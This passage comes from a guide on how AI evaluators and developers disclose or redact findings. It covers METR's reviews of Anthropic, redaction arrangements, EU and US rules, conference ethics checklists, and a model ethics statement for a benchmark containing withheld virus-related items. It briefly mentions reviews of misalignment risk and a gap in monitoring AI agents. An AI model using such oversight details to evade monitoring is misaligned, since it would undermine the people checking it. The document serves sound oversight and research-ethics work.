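A checker can also catch a public statement that is true but leaves the wrong impression. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR found in the private version. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with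 the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, and adds that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

How much an attestation should reassure anyone depends on how often the checker misses problems. Suppose a checker examines all 26 silent cases from the earlier example, 18 dangerous and 8 safe, and clears 90% of the safe models but also wrongly clears some of the dangerous ones.

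| Dangerous models wrongly cleared | Chance that a cleared model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| 5% | 11% |
| 20% | 33% |
| 90% | 69% |

When a thorough checker reports no problems, the estimated risk falls well below the original 20%. If the checker misses a fifth of the problems, the estimate is 33%, so readers should still be more worried than they were before the findings were withheld. The checker in the last row clears nearly everything, so that checker's statement gives readers almost no information.

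Outside checkers miss more when developers limit what they can see. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that outside evaluators often receive limited access, technical information they can't verify, and days rather than weeks to work. Two evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Many can only send questions to a model and read the answers, without examining its internal workings or training it further to draw out hidden abilities. An attestation should therefore state what the checker saw, how long the work took and what the developer refused to show. For its work on Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR disclosed that it had seen a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public version, and had received answers to more than two dozen questions.

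Even giving a reviewer full access doesn't solve the problem when the evidence is ambiguous. In its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure what to make of it. An attestation works better for a question with a clear answer, such as whether a marking scheme is correct, than for one where experts might interpret the same evidence differently, because the public then hears only one interpretation and no outsider can offer another.

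The checker's interests matter too. Four of the eight people who wrote STREAM work for METR or SecureBio, which carry out this kind of review and would gain influence if more developers asked for it. This doesn't make the advice wrong, but attestations should come from more than a handful of organisations, and each should disclose its ties to the developer.

### Who controls the redactions

An independent evaluator can inform the public only if the developer lets it publish, and the terms of that permission have varied considerably within a single year.

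| Work | What the company could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| METR's Frontier Risk Report on four companies, early 2026 | Decide which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, but not block the report | Some context is missing without a mark at each gap |
| Investigation at OpenAI by METR and Redwood Research, July and August 2026 | Redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the scope and terms | The published report explained how much the redactions mattered |
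| METR's review of the section on misalignment in Anthropic's risk report, October 2026 | Veto the review or redact any part of it | No redactions; minor changes of wording and method |
| METR's assessment of the pace of research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) note in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they had agreed to the veto before Anthropic announced new arrangements, and that they expected different terms in future. Under those arrangements, six METR staff work at Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company can't veto their conclusions.

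A veto does damage even if the company never uses it openly. Suppose an evaluator writes ten reviews, three of them unfavourable, and the company blocks two of the three. The public then sees seven favourable reviews and one unfavourable one, and has no way of knowing that two were withheld.

The last two rows of the table show that a company's formal power is a poor guide to how much the public will learn. Anthropic could have blocked the October review, but it removed nothing. It could not veto the November assessment, yet readers saw much less of the evidence. The October review drew only on the company's internal risk report, while the November team had seen far more secret material, so there was more to remove. Greater access makes an evaluator's judgement better informed, but it can also mean that more of the evidence is removed before publication.

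Unfavourable findings do reach the public. In May, METR (2026) published its view that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The section relied partly on a survey about how people used the models, and METR objected to the survey's sample size and the wording and framing of its questions. When a company allows such a review to be published, readers have some reason to trust the favourable ones.

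*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) sets out four options for what an evaluator working inside a company might publish. Publishing nothing protects sensitive information and makes companies more willing to take part, but leaves the public uninformed. Stating only that a review took place is little better and may be worse, because people could assume the company passed. A summary gives the main findings and the limits on the evaluator's access. A detailed report adds the evidence and reasoning, so that outsiders can find mistakes, but it takes longer to prepare and contains more for the company to redact.

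They recommend detailed reports at least every three months. The company would have a limited time to correct factual errors and could redact only narrowly defined kinds of information. The evaluator would keep control of the text and say whether any redaction affected the conclusions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed similar limits, under which a company could remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

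"Commercially sensitive" is the weak point in that list, because almost any informative fact about how a company builds its models has some commercial value. A broad reading would permit nearly all of Anthropic's November removals. A narrower rule would require the company to tell the evaluator which rival could use the fact and how, and would let the evaluator publish any disagreement.

Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause, which would let a company block the findings as long as the public still learned the purpose and dates of the review. This is better than a secret veto because the public would know that findings had been withheld. If a company used the clause after every bad review, readers would soon infer that the withheld findings were bad. The clause may be a reasonable concession to persuade a reluctant company to accept its first review, but it is hard to justify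 for one that already accepts them.

Evaluators can describe their redactions without revealing the contents. Sato, who works at METR, listed the redactions from its GPT-5 evaluation in an online comment: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background to an interim report that METR had given OpenAI. None of these redactions affected the conclusions. The list took three lines, and every report should include one. But METR found some of Anthropic's redactions in November difficult to describe without revealing what they covered.

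An evaluator that can't publish a serious finding needs another way to report it. Charnock and colleagues propose going first to a named senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or another oversight body, and in exceptional cases to the government. The evaluator's staff would also keep their legal rights as whistleblowers. Private reporting can work quickly. During METR's first assessment inside Anthropic, the company fixed a gap in its monitoring of AI agents less than 24 hours after METR found it. But there was apparently no agreed procedure in case Anthropic refused.

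### What the law requires

Publication is no longer entirely voluntary for the largest developers. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a set of commitments that developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the version published in July 2025, signatories send a full model report to the EU's AI Office. They also publish a summary that describes the results and safeguards in general terms, if this is necessary to assess or reduce large-scale risks. They can leave out details that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

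California's SB 53, as enacted in September 2025, is more specific about redaction. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must also describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

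The Californian and European rules both let developers withhold information for commercial reasons as well as for safety. Neither requires the public version to contain a sample question or a margin of error, so a developer could comply with both and still do badly on STREAM's checklist. California's rule helps ordinary readers more, because they can see that something is missing and why. The European rules rely on the regulator, which can compare the full report with the public summary.

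The rules are less specific about models that a company uses only internally. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues explain that SB 53 calls for quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, and the European code calls for a description of how the developer has used the model. Neither specifies which facts about internal use a company must disclose or make public.

They also differ on outside checks. The European code calls for independent evaluators to have "appropriate" access but does not define the term, so it could mean anything from a few days of questioning the model to a full examination of its internal workings. A newer Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with it. Such an audit would make it harder for a developer to ignore its own published framework, but it would not check whether a particular test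 was sound.

None of these rules covers the university group, which evaluates models but doesn't build them. The group could still follow California's rule voluntarily by saying what kind of material it withheld and why, and by keeping the full version for five years in case someone with the authority to see it asks.

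## Writing the ethics statement

Even without a legal duty, the university group has to meet the requirements of the conference where it submits its paper. Many conferences ask authors to discuss the risks of their work in an ethics statement, a checklist or both. The group can use the statement to record what it withheld and why, but conferences rarely ask for that directly.

### What conferences ask

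In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required every paper to include a section on its broader impact, covering both good and harmful consequences for society. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine et al., 2021) reports that the organisers dropped the separate section a year later, after concluding that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. NeurIPS (2021) replaced it with a checklist, which it developed with input from dozens of researchers and from specialists in AI ethics.

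*Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reprints the current checklist with its own answers. One question is about safeguards for the "responsible release of data or models that have a high risk for misuse". The examples are language models, image generators and scraped datasets, which are all artefacts, meaning things that authors make and other people can use. A finding is not an artefact, so if the university group withholds its 20 virus items, it can truthfully answer "not applicable", even though its paper still shows that an open-weight model outscores the median biologist.

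The checklist's question on broader impacts comes closer to covering findings. NeurIPS expects authors to point out a harmful application if there is "a direct path" to it, and to consider both misuse and wrong results. But its examples are again technologies, such as generative models that people could use to make deepfakes, so evaluators have to work out for themselves that a ranking of models can also help an attacker. NeurIPS (2026) has since required authors in its evaluations and datasets track to supply a machine-readable description of how they created a dataset, its limitations and its intended use, which is also information about an artefact.

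ACL Rolling Review, which runs peer review for major conferences on language technology, has a checklist that asks all authors whether they discussed any potential risks. Its guidance covers harm from malicious use, from technology that works as intended, and from technology that gives wrong results. Authors may answer "no" if they explain why. Editors can reject a paper without review if its authors systematically leave out explanations and references to the relevant sections. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced the rule that completed checklists now appear with accepted papers, so anyone can read the answers.

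Some computer security conferences ask for more. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) compares the 2026 rules of six. USENIX Security expects authors to identify who could gain or lose from the work, weigh the harms, explain the decision to go ahead and list any risks they did not reduce. NDSS tells authors to anticipate the "negative consequences of both conducting and publishing their research", which covers findings as well as artefacts. All six reserve the right to reject papers that don't comply.

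*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes that NeurIPS regulate safety claims too. Authors would list every claim that an advanced model is safe enough, along with the evidence needed to check it. A confidential panel could examine evidence that is too sensitive to publish. If even the panel could not see the evidence, authors could mention the claim as background but could not use it to argue that a model is safe to release.

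This rule is sensible because an evaluator who hides the evidence has to settle for a weaker conclusion. It guards against unsupported reassurance, but it would not require the university group to consider whether its ranking helps an attacker.

### What authors write

Ashurst and colleagues collected the broader impact sections of all 1,898 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2020. They read the shortest ones and found that about 10% of papers had in effect opted out, for example by stating that the section was "not applicable". The rate was 25% for theory papers and 2% for application papers. The average section was 169 words long. The longest, in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, was 4,337 words and included a detailed discussion of misuse.

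Synonyms for "positive" appeared more often than synonyms for "negative", 4.6 times per section compared with 3.6. Ashurst and colleagues acknowledge that word counts are a crude measure of what authors thought, but a separate study of 300 sections also found that some authors left out harms or mentioned them only briefly. In a survey that Ashurst and colleagues cite, just under half of the authors had spent less than an hour on the section. Nobody required the sections to meet any standard of quality, so authors had little reason to spend longer.

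A checklist takes less time but does not solve this problem. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) studied 3,214 checklists from EMNLP 2025, a large conference on language technology. They extracted the answers with software and a language model, then checked 2,911 items by hand and found three errors. They conclude that 53% of authors in the main track (1,809 papers) dismissed the potential risks of their work.

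"Dismissed" may be too strong. Jinnath and Zhao examined 223 "no" answers to the question on risks, from about 12% of main-track papers. Most of the 53% therefore seem to have answered "not applicable", which needs no explanation. Some of those authors may have thought about the risks and found none.

Jinnath and Zhao also measured the length of 2,074 justifications for answering "no" to any question on the checklist, and found that 44.9% were empty or no more than ten words long. On the risk question, 17.1% of the justifications were empty. Even some authors who said they had discussed risks referred readers to a limitations section that covered only technical details.

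Happe and Cito examined 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that introduced language-model agents for breaking into computer systems, a field where the danger is more obvious. They found the papers through a database search and by following citations. Happe scored each paper on 11 aspects of ethics, two language models scored them again, and both researchers reviewed the disagreements.

| What the authors reported | Papers | Share |
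|---|---|---|
| Protecting their own experiment, for example by isolating the agent | 49 | 91% |
| Recognising dual use | 31 | 57% |
| A concrete countermeasure against misuse | 8 | 15% |
| Weighing harms against benefits and stating a decision | 4 | 7% |

Almost all the teams took care to keep their agent from damaging anything during the study, but few said how they would stop someone else from using it. Even among the 31 papers that recognised dual use, 15 reported no countermeasure, not even general advice on securing a computer.

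The figures count only what authors wrote, so they leave out any team that kept its code private for safety but didn't give that reason. In 43% of the papers, the authors did not say whether they had released their code. Happe and Cito also excluded benchmarks and capability evaluations, so their results can't show how often evaluators make the same omission. Publishing an agent that can attack a real network is more dangerous than publishing most test scores, so authors who do it have more to explain.

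Most of the papers predate the 2026 rules, but Happe and Cito doubt that the rules will close the gap, because authors can satisfy most of the rules by describing who might be harmed. They want conferences to ask what concrete steps prevent the harm and what remaining harm the authors accept.

### When "no risk" is the right answer

A short answer may be correct for most benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues used scores that developers had already published to rank 158 benchmarks by how useful they still are. They answered "not applicable" to the NeurIPS question on safeguards. Their one-sentence explanation, that they were releasing only code and descriptive data, seems sufficient.

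The share of authors who report no risk is therefore weak evidence of how many of them are wrong. Suppose 100 evaluators each submit a benchmark, ten of the benchmarks could realistically help someone cause harm, and 53 evaluators report no risk. Those 53 could have submitted anywhere from none to all ten of the risky benchmarks, and somebody would have to read the papers to find out.

Length is also a poor test of a justification. Jinnath and Zhao would class "All questions come from published school textbooks" as brief because it has seven words, but it gives a reason that readers can check. They acknowledge that a ten-word justification may be perfectly adequate, yet they recommend a minimum word count. A minimum would catch empty answers, but authors could meet it with padding, so it would be better to require a reason.

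"No risk of misuse" and "no risk" are different claims, though, and the second is rarely true of an evaluation. Any score can mislead a reader who trusts it too much, and ACL Rolling Review's definition of risk includes harm from wrong results. The author of a harmless benchmark should therefore write two sentences, one for each kind of risk. For a test of spreadsheet skills, this would be enough:

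> The questions use functions described in the software's public manual, so an attacker would learn nothing new from them. The scores do not show that a model can keep a company's accounts without a person checking them.

### A stock statement, rewritten

The university group needs more than two sentences. Suppose its first draft reads:

> Careful evaluation supports the responsible deployment of language models, and our benchmark contributes to this goal. The benchmark consists of questions about laboratory protocols and poses no risk of misuse.

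At 30 words, this is three times the length that Jinnath and Zhao use to separate brief justifications from adequate ones. But the first sentence would fit any evaluation paper. It names nobody who will deploy a model and no decision that the scores could change, although the argument depends on both. The second sentence is false if the group releases the virus items. If the group withholds them, the sentence hides the decision that made the release safer. A better version would be:

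> Laboratories can use these scores to decide which language model, if any, deserves a supervised trial for troubleshooting everyday protocols. Serious harm is most likely to come from someone using our answers to repair a failed procedure for growing a dangerous virus. Twenty of our 200 items could help with this. Textbooks cover the general methods, but we could not find the corrections in these items online, and a reader without training could not tell whether a model's own suggestion was right. We have withheld the 20 items, their answers and the models' responses. Before running the test, we also decided to withhold each model's score on them, whether high or low. Vetted specialists can study the withheld material under supervision, and each developer has its own model's score. We will test other researchers' models on request, and we will review the restriction on 15 March 2028. We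 are also keeping 90 everyday items private until March 2029 at the latest, only so that developers cannot train on them. We name the models because laboratories could not use the scores otherwise. The names could help an attacker choose a model, but we judge that the benefit outweighs this risk because anyone can try all four and most of the test covers everyday work. A score of 62% does not show that a model can safely change diagnostic protocols unsupervised, because we told the models that every protocol had failed and did not test their advice in a laboratory. The combined score on the virus items does not show that the models are safe, because we tested them only with their safeguards on.

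The group can check its first sentence by imagining a different result. If the best model had scored 20%, a laboratory would probably not run a trial, so the score can change a decision. Some evaluators won't be able to name a decision their results could affect, because they ran a test out of scientific curiosity. They should say so, which is more honest than claiming a benefit to deployment.

The most likely harm is probably that a laboratory trusts the 62% figure too much. The last paragraph of the statement guards against this by explaining what the test left out.

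An ethics statement can itself create an attention hazard. The group mentions viruses without naming one and does not say which steps the models helped with most. The two biosecurity specialists who screened the items should read the statement too, since a team that has worked on a test for months may no longer notice which details are new to outsiders.

The group weighs the benefit against the risk in one sentence, which nearly all the authors Happe and Cito studied left out. The sentence is only a judgement, but it gives critics a specific claim to dispute. If the group has estimated the benefit and the added risk, it can put the figures and their ranges in an appendix.

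ACL Rolling Review encourages authors to look at its checklist early. This is good advice for evaluators, because they can still change the test if they draft the statement before writing it. If the group had tried at that stage to describe how its work was most likely to cause harm, it might have replaced the 20 virus items with safer proxy questions and had much less to withhold.

### What a good result does not license

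Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, give a good example of the last part of an ethics statement. They tested whether 11 models could write sound code for predicting risk in child welfare, healthcare and employment. Such code is hard to get right because past decisions affect the records it learns from. Help given to a family may have kept a child from harm, so a program that learns from that family's record may wrongly treat similar children as safe without help.

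With no hint about this problem, the newest models Zhang and Coston tested wrote suitable code for child welfare only 23% of the time. When the instructions spelled out the target, the necessary assumption and the method, 99% to 100% of the code was suitable. A company that sells prediction software to child welfare agencies could easily quote the second figure.

In their ethics section, Zhang and Coston warn that readers could take strong performance as evidence that an analysis "should be used in practice". They treat whether the code estimates the right quantity as a separate question from whether an agency should use the resulting system at all. The second question also depends on institutional power, unequal effects on different groups and other possible harms, none of which they tested.

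They make a similar point in the abstract, where far more people will see it. The university group should do the same, because a manager who reads only "the best model scored 62%, compared with 44% for biologists" will never reach the ethics statement. The group could add six words to that sentence, "on protocols known to have failed".

Zhang and Coston could have been more specific about who might misread their result. They also note that they "release no models or generative systems", which addresses the risk from released artefacts. That is enough for their paper, because a method for predicting risk correctly offers little to an attacker, but it would not be enough for a test with questions about viruses.

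### Signs of an empty statement

NeurIPS tells reviewers to flag questionable papers for a separate ethics review and suggests they use the authors' checklist. Reviewers have little time, and most can't judge whether a corrected step in growing a virus is dangerous, but they can recognise an ethics statement that contains nothing they could assess.

| Sign | What to ask the authors |
|---|---|
| The statement would fit another evaluation paper equally well | What is different about this test? |
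| The authors praise evaluation in general | Who will decide something differently because of this result? |
| They claim there is no risk and give no reason | What did you check, and who checked it? |
| They discuss the files they release but not the findings | Could the ranking or the named models help someone cause harm? |
| They recognise dual use and then change the subject | What did you do about it, and what risk did you accept? |
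| They describe only how they kept the experiment safe | What protects people after publication? |
| They call the information "publicly available" | Where is it, and could the person you are worried about find and use it? |
| They withhold material "for safety" without further detail | What kind of material is it, who can see it, and when will you review the decision? |
| They refer to a limitations section that covers only technical matters | Which uses does the score not support? |
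| The abstract promises more than the ethics statement allows | Which of the two should a buyer believe? |

Any one of these signs is a reason to ask the authors a question, but seldom a reason to reject the paper. For a spreadsheet test, they can answer most such questions in a single sentence. Reviewers should be stricter with a dangerous-capability evaluation and ask for an ethics review if the authors can't explain what they released.

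Reviewers should also avoid punishing candour. The rewritten statement looks more alarming than the stock one because the group admits that 20 of its items could help someone grow a virus. If a reviewer marks the paper down for this, the group will write the stock version next time. ACL Rolling Review already tells reviewers not to penalise honesty about limitations, and conferences should apply the same rule to honesty about risks.
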